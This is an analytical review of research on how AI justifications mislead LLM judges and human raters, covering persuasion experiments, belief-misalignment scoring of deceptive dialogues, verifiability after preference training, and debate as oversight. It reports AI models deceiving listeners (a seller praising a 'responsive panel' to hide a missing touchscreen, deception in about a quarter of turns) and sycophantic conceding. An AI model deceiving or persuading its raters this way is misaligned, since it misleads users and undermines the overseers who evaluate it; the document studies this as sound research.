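The same plain justifications lowered InternVL3.5-8B's rejection of wrong answers from 41.7% to 10.4% and raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 61.5% to 67.7%. Explanations made every judge more lenient except Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. Gemini's criterion moved by about the same small amount toward rejection whether it read a real explanation or generic text, so the arguments seem to have had little effect on it. Cai and colleagues used the lowest reasoning setting each interface offered, and Gemini's was higher than the other judges'. This may have helped Gemini, but they did not test it.

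Luna was better at telling right answers from wrong ones when it read an explanation, but generic text also produced more than half of the gain. It was less resistant on a second set of questions, about objects in everyday scenes, where a plain justification lowered the share of wrong answers it rejected from 75.0% to 70.8%.

The most effective persuasion techniques also differed between judges. Cai and colleagues measured the judges' agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if every judge responds to the techniques in the same pattern and near 0 if the patterns are unrelated. It was 0.14 for arguments written with access to the image and 0.16 for those written without it, so a technique that misinforms one judge badly may have little effect on another. But some of the disagreement is probably noise, since the techniques had similar average effects and the same judge's ranking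 of them changed considerably between the two kinds of argument (the median correlation was 0.24).

Overall susceptibility was much more stable. Judges misled more by GPT-5.4 mini's justifications also tended to be misled more by Gemini 3 Flash's, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation between the main questions and the everyday scenes was 0.77. How much a plausible explanation misinforms therefore depends heavily on the receiver, and an investigator can partly predict it from the receiver's reactions to other explanations.

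Explanations can also push judges in the opposite direction. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five LLM judges check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one, in which case a review on the page always revealed the error. The researchers varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work.

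The judges caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of claimed thoroughness. But each step up in claimed thoroughness raised the odds that a judge would reject a correct recommendation by about 44%. The most susceptible judge's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates of two Claude models barely changed. By the signaling-game measure, a longer account in support of a correct recommendation misinforms the susceptible judges.

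The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the opposite results. Chen and colleagues told their judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong and to verify its claims, and the decisive evidence was in plain text. A longer account gave these judges more claims to check, and when the reviews didn't say which restaurant they described, about 60% of the mistaken rejections cited that problem. Labeling the reviews removed this complaint, but some of the extra suspicion remained. JUPE's judges had to find the evidence in an image, which many read poorly, and could more easily rely on the explanation instead.

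### Belief misalignment

Other experiments try to measure what a receiver believes. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) sent six language models up to four persuasive messages arguing for false answers to yes-or-no questions. After each message, they asked the question again in a separate prompt and identified the model's answer from its first-token probabilities. They scored only reversals, so the results leave out smaller shifts in probability. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o mini scored 84.0% for robustness and Llama 3.2 3B scored 4.3%, where 100% means that persuasion never turned a right answer into a wrong one. Asking the models to state their confidence made them give in sooner, so eliciting a probability may change the credence it is meant to measure.

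Belief misalignment is the name that Abdulhai and colleagues gave to their measure of deception in dialogues, such as the one between a house seller and a buyer. Suppose a conversation concerns *k* yes-or-no facts, such as whether a house has a garage. Let φ be the list of true values, *b*⁰ the listener's beliefs at the start, *b*ⁿ those at the end and *n* the number of messages the speaker sent. The measure is

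$$R = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} |\varphi_i - b_i^{\,n}| \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} |\varphi_i - b_i^{\,0}|\right)$$

Each sum is the total error in the listener's beliefs, so a positive *R* means the conversation made those beliefs less accurate. In one of the paper's examples, a shop assistant sells a laptop that has a good processor and costs under $1,000, but is heavy, has a short battery life and lacks a touchscreen. Asked about the touchscreen, the assistant praises a "responsive panel". The customer ends up believing that the laptop is also light, has a long battery life and has a touchscreen. If the customer had started with correct beliefs, the error would have risen from 0 to 3 over seven messages, and *R* would be 0.43. An LLM judge was asked whether each message was deceptive, and it flagged none of them.

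A language model reads the conversation and guesses whether the listener believes each fact, answering 0 or 1, so the beliefs do not come from the listener's own probabilities. These guesses can be odd. In a charity example, the worker avoids mentioning that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. The paper attributes the donor's false belief on this point to the omission, but the donor already held that belief at the start, so it adds nothing to the score of 0.25. The whole increase comes from the last message, after which the model guesses that the donor doubts a planned kitchen that the worker has described throughout and believes that the charity has high administrative costs, which nobody has mentioned.

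The example also shows a limit of using the prior as the baseline. A speaker who leaves a false belief in place scores 0 for it, even if a candid speaker would have corrected it.

### Results and comparison with human judgments

Abdulhai and colleagues report scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.42 for the house-selling task. Before rescaling, scores in that task generally ran from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a seller who made the buyer's beliefs neither more nor less accurate would score 0.67, and the average of 0.42 would mean that buyers' beliefs became more accurate on average. The rescaled scores can be used to compare models, but a positive score does not show that anyone was misled. The paper's headline figure, that models deceive in about 26% of turns, matches the average of a different measure, in which an LLM judge labels each message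 as deceptive or not.

Instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 scored higher for deception than the base models when selling a house (0.67 against 0.20 for the 70B model) and lower when giving nutrition advice (0.33 against 0.52). Surprisingly, telling the house seller to lie lowered the score for four of the eight models, and telling it to be honest raised the score for five. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models may overcorrect when told to be truthful. Errors in the guessed beliefs, or buyers who discounted obvious lies, could also explain this.

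Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of the dialogues. The next best measure, the size of the change in the listener's beliefs in either direction, had a correlation of 0.74. With only 60 dialogues, the 95% interval around 0.79 is roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so the comparison is weak evidence that people's ratings depend on whether the listener's beliefs became more or less accurate. The three measures based on the speaker's words instead of the listener's beliefs did worse.

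### Belief misalignment and the log score

Because the guesses are 0 or 1, the published measure counts a change in a listener's credence in the truth only if it crosses the midpoint. The table shows how three changes in credence would score under this measure, the same formula with probabilities in place of guesses, and the log score.

| Credence in the truth | Increase in error, 0-or-1 guesses | Increase in error, probabilities | Loss in log score |
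|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.55 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.79 bits |
| 0.55 to 0.45 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.29 bits |
| 0.45 to 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 3.17 bits |

Replacing the guesses with probabilities, without otherwise changing the formula, would reward overconfidence. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.7 in each of many facts, and 70% of them are true. A listener with credences of 0.7 has an average error of 0.42 per fact. If a seller raises the listener's credences to 0.99 on every fact, the average error falls to 0.30, and the formula would count the seller as having informed the listener. The log score would fall from −0.88 to −2.00 bits, correctly showing that the listener is worse off.

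Dividing by the number of messages also makes the result depend on how long the speaker talks. An assistant who produces the same three false beliefs in three messages scores 1, while the one who took seven scores 0.43. The total loss in bits would be the same for both. An investigator could keep the multi-fact design and add up the log scores for the individual facts. The sum is the log score for the whole description if the listener treats the facts as independent.

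Even an accurate measure of belief may not predict what the receiver does. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), an intervention made Gemma 2 27B less likely to act on misinformation, even though its average credibility rating for the same items rose slightly, from 3.95 to 4.05. When a judge's verdict sets a reward, that verdict determines what the sender gains, so an experiment on functional deception needs to record both the judge's credence and its verdict.

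## Studies that give the same answers to judges and to human raters

The explanations that made Cai and colleagues' judges more lenient might affect people just as much, or hardly at all. To find out, a study has to show judges and people the same answers and, ideally, record each receiver's credence before and after it reads the justification. The existing paired studies instead record verdicts, ratings or a single stated confidence. The most informative of them compares yes-or-no verdicts with and without the justification.

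### Error verifiability

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call a model's justifications verifiable if they help a reader tell whether its answers are right. They sort the answers into four groups based on the rater's verdict on each answer without its justification. Each group's score is the share of its answers that the rater judges correctly once the justification is added.

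| | Rater accepted the bare answer | Rater rejected the bare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Share the rater still accepts | Share the rater now accepts |
| Answer is wrong | Share the rater now rejects | Share the rater still rejects |

The overall measure, balanced verifiability, is the unweighted average of the four scores, so a rater can't do well by accepting everything. If a model is right 90% of the time, such a rater judges 90% of its answers correctly but scores only 0.5, because it misjudges every wrong answer.

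Wrong answers that the rater rejected when they were shown without a justification matter most for measuring misinformation. If the rater accepts one of them after reading the justification, the justification has presumably moved the rater's credence away from the truth. As in other studies that record only verdicts, shifts too small to change the verdict go undetected.

### Forty problems and nineteen students

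To check whether LLM judges could stand in for people, Zhu and colleagues gave the same 40 answers to competition mathematics problems to 19 undergraduates and three LLM judges (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). Each student judged eight answers shown without the model's justification and eight shown with it, alternating between the two, and never saw the same problem twice. Students had about three minutes per problem and could not use scratch paper or a calculator. The LLM judges saw all 40 answers both with and without the justification. In one version they replied yes or no immediately, and in another they wrote their reasoning first.

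| | Answer alone | Answer alone, judge reasons first | With justification | With justification, judge reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' accuracy | 0.550 | 0.850 | 0.848 | 0.908 |
| Students' accuracy | 0.836 | – | 0.809 | – |
| Judge–student agreement (kappa) | 0.065 | 0.481 | 0.501 | 0.488 |

Justifications raised the accuracy of the judges that replied immediately from 0.550 to 0.848 and lowered the students' accuracy from 0.836 to 0.809. At face value, the same text informed the judges and slightly misinformed the students, but both changes need caveats.

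The judges started low partly because of how the researchers chose the problems. They took ten answers from each of the four cells, which were based on a judge's immediate verdicts on the bare answers. A judge had therefore already misjudged half the problems, which kept accuracy on the bare answers near 0.5. On a random sample, the judges would probably have started higher and gained less.

The students' accuracy fell by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. If all 19 gave eight verdicts in each setting, 127 and 123 out of 152 verdicts were correct, and the standard error of the difference is over four points. These students were also unusually hard to mislead. To qualify, they had to judge at least four out of five competition answers correctly in a pretest that showed them the justifications, and identify any faulty step. Their pay rose with their accuracy. A hurried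 rater with less training might lose much more accuracy after reading a persuasive justification.

### Agreement on verdicts and agreement on shifts

Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. With justifications, kappa between judges and students was about 0.5, and Zhu and colleagues take this as support for using judges as substitutes.

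However, two raters who are usually right will usually agree, even if they never make the same mistake. Suppose half the answers are right, one rater has accuracy *a* and the other *b* on right and wrong answers alike, and their mistakes are unrelated. Then the expected kappa is

$$\kappa = (2a - 1)(2b - 1)$$

Putting the accuracies from the study into this formula gives nearly the kappas that the researchers observed.

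| Setting | Observed kappa | Expected if mistakes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.065 | 0.07 |
| Answer alone, judge reasons first | 0.481 | 0.47 |
| With justification | 0.501 | 0.43 |
| With justification, judge reasons first | 0.488 | 0.50 |

The only visible excess is 0.07, about one standard error, for immediate verdicts with the justification. The judges were roughly as accurate as the students, but kappa provides almost no evidence that the same justifications fooled both.

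Even if two receivers agreed perfectly after reading a justification, their agreement would show little about how much each one's probabilities had changed. Suppose a student gives a wrong answer a 0.2 probability of being correct and raises this to 0.7 after reading the justification. A judge starts at 0.8 and ends at 0.7. Both accept the answer, so their verdicts agree. But the justification misinformed only the student, whose probability for the truth (that the answer is wrong) fell from 0.8 to 0.3, a loss of 1.42 bits. The judge's probability for the truth rose from 0.2 to 0.3, a gain of 0.58 bits.

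No student judged the same answer with and without its justification, so the study cannot show a shift like this student's. For each answer, one can at best compare about four students who saw it alone with about four others who saw it with the justification. Each student also rated their confidence in every verdict on a five-point scale, and combining the rating with the verdict could give a rough credence.

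Matching the judge's ability to the student's made the comparison fairer. A judge that has to reply at once cannot work through a competition problem, so its verdict on a bare answer is close to a guess. Letting it reason raised its accuracy to 0.850, close to the students' 0.836, and raised kappa from 0.065 to 0.481. A judge that cannot work out the answer depends more on the justification, so if it starts out knowing less than the person, the same justification will tend to shift it further. Similarly, Cai and colleagues found that persuasive arguments had about half the usual effect on questions their judges could answer.

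For the rest of their experiments, Zhu and colleagues let the judges reason about the bare answer but required an immediate verdict when the justification was present, since those settings most resembled the students. The two verdicts therefore come, in effect, from two different receivers, and a judge may change its verdict because it can no longer reason rather than because of what it has read. When the judges reasoned both times, justifications raised their accuracy by 5.8 points, while the students' accuracy fell by 2.7. With so few problems, that difference is suggestive at most.

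### Wrong answers from better-trained models

Zhu and colleagues then used the judges alone to study how training affects verifiability. They tested two small open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, at several stages of training. The important comparison is between a model trained to imitate example answers and the same model after direct preference optimization (DPO), which further trains it to favor the preferred answer in each pair.

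On grade-school math problems, Zhu and colleagues looked at Tulu's wrong answers that the judges had accepted without seeing a justification. When the judges then read Tulu's justifications, they caught 71.7% of these errors for the model before DPO and 60.2% for the model after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every answer more fluent, which removes cues that an answer is wrong.

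The full results, for two models on four sets of questions, suggest that the judges became more lenient after DPO. In all eight combinations of model and question set, they were less likely to stand by their rejection of a wrong answer and more likely to accept a right answer that they had rejected when they judged it on its own. Balanced verifiability rose in six of the eight. In signal detection terms, the judges' criterion moved toward acceptance, and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly decline.

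The wrong answers also changed between stages, since Tulu's accuracy on the grade-school problems rose from 66% to 82% and the remaining errors were probably on harder questions. Only about 36 of the 200 answers were wrong after DPO, and the 60.2% comes from the subset of those that the judges had accepted on their own.

Justifications from larger models had a bigger effect. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, judges that had correctly rejected a bare wrong answer from OLMo 2 still rejected it 84% of the time after reading the justification. For wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, the figure was only 28%. The justifications may not account for the whole difference, because DeepSeek's errors were probably on harder questions and the judges no longer had a chance to reason.

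No student read any of these answers. A human test would use questions that a model got wrong both before and after DPO and ask people for their credence in each wrong answer, first without its justification and then with it. If people's credences also moved further from the truth after DPO, the judges would have predicted a real effect on people. If only the judges' credences did, preference training would have exploited a weakness specific to judges. Grade-school arithmetic would be a poor choice for this test, since capable adults would reject most of the wrong answers unaided.

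### A trust score and two annotators

In *Beyond Belief*, the judge was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. It rated how believable news-like claims would seem to an average reader, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two annotators who could not see its ratings answered nearly the same question for 180 of the claims, on a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation between the judge's score and the annotators' average rating was 0.22.

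The annotators did not agree closely with each other either. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.44, but this explains only part of the gap. A standard correction for noise in the ratings, which divides the correlation by the square root of their reliability, raises it from 0.22 to about 0.28. The selection of claims may also have lowered the correlation. Two-thirds of the 180 claims had passed a filter that required a trust score of at least 0.60, and correlations tend to shrink when scores are bunched together.

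The annotators also compared pairs of claims. In 46 pairs, the filter had accepted one claim and rejected the other, and both annotators chose the same claim. They chose the accepted claim 29 times, or 63%, which could be chance (*p* = 0.10). The filter also required the judge to predict that people would share the claim, so this comparison did not test the trust score alone.

These results are a reason not to use a small judge's prediction of how people will react in place of their actual reactions. They do not show whether the claims that mislead the judge would also mislead people. Annotators checked 150 claims that had passed the filter and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. Most of the claims were therefore true, so believing them would not mean being misled, and nobody measured what the annotators believed beforehand.

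### Judges that agree with one another

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) explains why using the majority verdict of several judges instead of one judge's verdict helps less when their mistakes are correlated. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time reach the right majority verdict 90% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, the paper's formula gives only 82%.

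Judges' mistakes appear to be strongly related. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares several judges on nine sets of material that people had already rated, including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. One judge was Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. On the items behind Jev's 84 most confident errors in these seven sets, three LLM judges gave the same wrong rating as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). Unrelated errors would have produced about 50%.

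An "error" here means a difference from the human label, which is usually a rounded average of several raters' scores. On sets with more than one rater, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed. The judges also tended to give lower ratings than people, perhaps because the raters had instructions that the judges were not given. Still, if a justification convinces four judges, an investigator should not count this as four pieces of evidence that it would convince a person.

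Decision models could be useful receivers because they give probabilities, which most leading chat models no longer show. On the two sets with yes-or-no labels, Jev's average calibration error was between 0.06 and 0.10.

The evidence from legal reasoning is more ambiguous. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyze 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three LLM judges rated how thorough each step of its reasoning was, on a five-point scale. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa, but allowing for several raters and ordered scales), was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. The correlation between each judge's ratings and the students' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but no substitute for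 people.

The students agreed more than their alpha suggests. Their ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but most ratings were 4 or 5, so alpha treats much of this agreement as chance. This bunching also limits the judges' correlations with the students. By the same noise correction as before, even a judge that tracked the students' shared opinion perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with their average, so the best judge's 0.33 is less weak than it looks. The judges and the students also ranked the three prompts that the researchers tried in the same order.

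*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes another bias that LLM judges share with each other but not with people. The judges' ratings of a model's behavior tended to match the model's description of itself, but human ratings of the same samples did not. Length, formatting and signs of enthusiasm did not explain the match. Using several judges would not remove a bias like this, because they all have it.

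### Longer explanations

The best evidence on how length affects people comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). The study asked 301 people for the probability that a language model's answer was correct, which is a credence in the sense used for judges. Most participants could not answer the questions unaided. One experiment varied both the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded. The shortest version was a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

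People gave higher probabilities to answers with short explanations than to bare statements, and the highest to answers with long explanations. But the explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The chance that they gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one was 0.57 with bare statements and 0.54 with long explanations, and guessing would give 0.5.

Cai and colleagues found the same pattern in judges, which accepted both right and wrong answers more often when given explanations. As with the judges, the net effect on accuracy depends on how often the sender is wrong. If long explanations raise a reader's probability from 0.6 to 0.7 for every answer, and half the answers are right, the reader loses an average of 0.10 bits per answer. The models in the multiple-choice experiments were right only about half the time because the researchers had picked questions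 on which the models' confidence varied widely.

Steyvers and colleagues also found that the model's own token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones 75% to 78% of the time, compared with 59% to 60% for people who read the model's ordinary explanations. Because the model was assessing its own answers, this compares sender with receiver and does not show what a separate judge would have believed. But the model had information about its likely errors that its explanations did not convey.

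In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims using model explanations or retrieved passages had an average confidence above 0.6 even when their verdicts were wrong.

Judges also react to length, often more strongly than people do. In the study of 25 models, response length had a correlation of 0.87 with judges' ratings of verbosity, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. These correlations concern how raters perceive length, not whether they believe longer answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that LLM judges favor longer answers more than people do. Stronger judges are less susceptible. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested judges on answers padded with harmless generic text. Its measure of bias toward length was 0.547 for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for MiniMax's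 much larger models.

### Formatting and other surface cues

The size of the gap between judges and people depends on the cue. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares versions of the same answer with and without markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points. Over 30 pairs, two people preferred the markdown version 57% of the time, and four of the five judges preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The human rate is based on only 60 verdicts, so it is uncertain by at least six points, but that is too little to explain the larger gaps. By contrast, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and judges.

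Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested seven judges on answers from nine benchmarks, changing the presentation while keeping the facts and logic fixed. They added citations, made the wording longer or more scholarly, or appended a note that most earlier reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. These changes moved the judges' scores, and negative cues produced the largest shifts. The researchers also asked people to rate the quality of the answers for the changes to length and wording, and these ratings stayed about the same.

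This is good evidence that some changes affect judges but not people. An investigator who measured only the judges' scores would wrongly conclude that the new wording misleads readers. But the ratings measured quality, and scholarly wording might make people more confident that an answer is true without raising their opinion of its quality.

### Confident and hesitant wording

People respond strongly to how certain a model sounds. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, people thought an answer was much less likely to be correct when the model said "I am not sure" than when it said "I am somewhat sure", and they thought it most likely to be correct when it said "I am sure".

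On a different task, such wording affected LLM judges but not people. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark in which a judge receives a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decides whether the model's answer is correct. The model's answers were rewritten to sound more or less certain. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers in their neutral wording but only 47.8% when they contained phrases such as "I'm not sure". For the larger Llama 3 70B, the rate fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges went by whether the answer was correct, whatever its wording.

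The results for people are compatible because the two tasks gave them different information. People who have the reference answer have no reason to care how certain the model sounds. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had little other information, so for them a hesitant tone was reasonable evidence of a mistake. The small judge counted hesitancy against an answer even though it had the reference answer.

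Access to a reference answer may also explain some of the best results for judges. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 judges and three expert annotators per answer scored 1,994 answers by comparing them with a reference. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.80, and 27 judges agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. A high correlation with human scores was not enough to pass, because a judge can rank answers as people do while scoring them all too low. In the paper's example, a judge that scores 0.3 points below people has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. An investigator could correct such a constant offset with a few human labels.

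This kind of agreement does not show that a judge and a person would be misled in the same way. A rater with the reference answer already knows the truth, so a persuasive wrong answer is unlikely to change its credence. The human raters whose errors matter for training usually have no reference answer.

Matching a model's wording to its confidence might reduce the harm. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only responses in which the explanation's tone matched the model's token probability. The probabilities people gave became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When Zhu and colleagues rewrote a model's least confident justifications to sound uncertain, their judges' balanced verifiability typically rose by less than 0.02, and hedging every justification usually worked at least as well. They attribute this to the small models they tested,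 whose confidence often did not reflect their errors. People might have gained just as little from those models' hedges.

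## Studies of belief change under persuasion and debate

Zhu and colleagues' study could not show whether a justification changed any one student's mind. Research on persuasion and debate comes closer, because researchers ask people what they think of a claim before and after showing them arguments. Several recent studies have done something similar with language models. The arguments come from forum users or from models assigned to one side, and nobody is grading an answer, so how much these studies can show about misleading answers depends on their design.

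### Replies that changed a view

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters mark replies that change their view with the Greek letter delta. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used these marks to compare people with language models. They paired each of 3,016 replies that had received a delta with a reply to the same post that had not. They showed every reply separately to eight models, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.5, told each model that it had written the original post, and asked whether the reply had changed its view.

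GPT-4o mini's answers matched the posters' least often, at 53.9% (kappa 0.08), and GPT-5.5's matched most often, at 58.9% (kappa 0.18). Random guessing would match 50% of the time, since half the replies had won a delta.

The models differed much more in how often they reported a changed view. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reported that 84% of the successful replies and 75% of the unsuccessful ones had changed its view. For GLM-4.7 the figures were 38% and 27%. Both models had a signal detection sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.3, so they were equally poor at distinguishing the replies that had persuaded people from those that had not.

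Each mark records one poster's reaction, and another reader with the same opinion might have reacted differently, so low agreement does not prove that models change their minds differently from people in general. Nobody measured how well a second person could predict a poster's deltas, so 58.9% has no human baseline. The models agreed with one another more than with the posters (kappas of 0.19 to 0.55), but they all worked from the same text, while each poster also had a background that the models had no access to.

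Chen and colleagues estimated how each feature of a reply affected the odds that it would change a view. In the table, a number above 1 means the feature was associated with more persuasion.

| Feature of the reply | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other sites | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words that are not in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Assertive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 |
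| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 | 0.90 |

People and models both responded most to length and differed most clearly on novelty. Replies that added new content did better with people and worse with models, which favored replies that stayed close to the post. If the same holds for rating, an answer that echoes the question's wording would raise a judge's credence more than a person's. Assertive wording had a small effect on people and no detectable effect on models.

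The estimated effects of formatting on people and on models are almost identical, though Chen and colleagues also conclude that models respond more to it. Only the effect on models was statistically significant, with the effect on people narrowly missing the threshold. This is unsurprising because the regression for models had eight times as many verdicts.

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 label each reply for appeals to reason, emotion and credibility. Purely emotional replies persuaded 41.7% of posters but only 24.3% of models on average. The roughly 900 replies that combined all three appeals persuaded 57.1% of posters and 65.9% of models. They infer that models give too little weight to emotion and too much to credibility. Both inferences are uncertain, because there were only about 60 purely emotional replies, and the 13 replies that relied on credibility alone persuaded about 30%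 of both posters and models.

### Playing the poster or watching from outside

Chen and colleagues then had each model predict, as an outside observer, whether the reply had changed the poster's view, instead of playing the poster itself. All eight models became harder to persuade. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 24% of the successful replies and 17% of the others, down from 84% and 75%, and its verdicts in the two roles agreed on only 41% of replies. GLM-4.7, which had already resisted most replies as the poster, gave the same verdict in both roles 90% of the time.

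Their explanation is that a model playing the poster faces the arguer directly and tends to concede, much as chatbots tend to agree with their users. People usually make the opposite error, expecting a persuasive message to influence others more than themselves.

A researcher could conclude that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is much easier or much harder to persuade than people, depending on the prompt. The observer's role made the models' use of most textual features more like people's, but it did not make the models good at predicting deltas. Neither prompt asks for the model's own credence, since one asks it to pretend to hold an opinion and the other asks it to predict somebody else's. Anyone who measures a judge's credence before and after a justification should at least keep the judge's role the same both times, because a change of role may shift the credence more than the justification does.

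The forum also has no record of which posts are correct. Only 28% of the posts made a factual claim, and the rest expressed values or proposed policies. Chen and colleagues did not check which of the factual claims were true, so a delta may mean that a reply corrected the poster or that it misled them. The study can show which kinds of argument persuade people and models, but not which of them misinform.

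### A listener with explicit beliefs

A delta also doesn't record how far a belief moved or when. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 before a conversation with GPT-5, after each of its messages, and at the end. GPT-5 argued against whichever side the person leaned toward, and its instructions allowed it to lie. Of 84 people who discussed the claim "Social media are making people stupid", 44 shifted by only 4 points on average. The other 40 shifted by an average of 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then moved partway back.

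Recruiting people for each experiment is expensive, so researchers often prompt a language model to play the listener. Moore and colleagues compared this with a listener built on a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs in which the probability of each depends on others. For the claim about social media, one linked belief might be that short videos reduce people's attention span. A language model proposed the linked beliefs for each claim, and a second model scored how plausible each combination of true and false beliefs was. The researchers turned those scores into conditional probabilities.

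When a message arrives, another language model splits it into separate arguments. For each argument, it estimates the support *p* that the argument gives to the persuader's side, from 0 to 1, and the relevance *r* of the argument to each belief. It also scores the argument's use of reason, emotion and credibility. Every simulated listener is susceptible to one of these, which determines the argument's force, φ. The network then computes

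$$u = 2(p - 0.5) \qquad f = \frac{\varphi\, r}{3} \qquad LR = \begin{cases} 1 + f u & \text{if } u > 0 \\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1 + f|u|} & \text{if } u < 0 \end{cases}$$

and multiplies the odds of the belief by *LR*. Suppose the listener gives a probability of 0.50 to the belief about attention spans, and an argument for it has *p* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.5. Then *u* is 0.8, the odds rise by a factor of 1.4, and the probability rises to 0.58. If the claim about social media has a probability of 0.8 when that belief is true and 0.3 when it is false, the probability of the claim rises from 0.55 to 0.59. Finally, a language model writes a reply that fits the listener's new beliefs.

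GPT-5.4 read samples of the conversations and belief reports and scored how human the listener seemed, from 0 to 100. Real people averaged 80.0, the network listener 81.3, and a prompted model 64.7. A second prompted model, which had a description of the network in its prompt but did not use the update rule, scored 64.2. Updating the linked beliefs by rule therefore apparently made the listener seem more human, since describing them in the prompt did not raise the score.

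The prompted listeners also gave odd results. In one test, the persuader only repeated a sentence such as "This proposition is true", followed by the claim. This moved the two prompted listeners an average of 8 and 10 points more than GPT-5's arguments did, but it moved the network listener 7 points less. In another case, a prompted listener went from 1% to 93% when GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the right to vote, but stayed at 99% when GPT-5 argued the opposite.

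These results support the network, but less strongly than the scores of 81 and 64 suggest, because a language model gave the scores and may have favored smooth, sensible changes of mind that real people do not always make. A more direct test started each listener from beliefs that real participants had reported and compared its final beliefs with those of people who had started with similar beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network, 0.145 for both prompted models, and 0.151 when one participant was used to predict another. The network seemed more human but did not predict people noticeably better than the prompted models, although the test covered only one claim.

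Moore and colleagues did not test the repeated sentence on people either. People would probably resist it, since Steyvers and colleagues' participants gave lower probabilities to bare statements than to answers with explanations.

As a model of a human receiver, the network's main advantage is that its credence is an explicit number and changes by a known rule, so an investigator can see which argument raised a belief and by how much. But language models supplied the links, the probabilities and the ratings of each argument, and the researchers chose the update rule instead of fitting it to people's reports. A network fitted to human data might react quite differently.

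The choice of listener matters most when the listener is used to improve a persuader. Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders: five leading language models and a single repeated sentence. The repeated sentence ranked first with one prompted listener, second with the other, and last with the network. A persuader trained against either prompted listener, with that listener held fixed, could learn that repetition works better than argument.

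The claims in this study were mostly matters of opinion, so no one can say whether GPT-5 misinformed its listeners, even when it lied. The procedure would suit a study of misleading answers well if the claims had known answers, because an investigator could then calculate how many bits of information the person lost with each message. However, asking for a rating after every message may change the ratings, as seems to have happened when Huang and colleagues asked models to state their confidence.

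### One adviser or two debaters

Debate experiments do use questions with known answers. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner, in the hope that it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. The best-known test is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which used questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debate made both human and model judges more accurate, and people reached up to 88% accuracy. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved the judges' accuracy, presumably because the debater arguing for the right answer could make better use of the extra skill.

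Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is right about half the time. Consultancy is closer to rating than debate is, because a rater usually reads one model's case for its own answer with no opposing argument.

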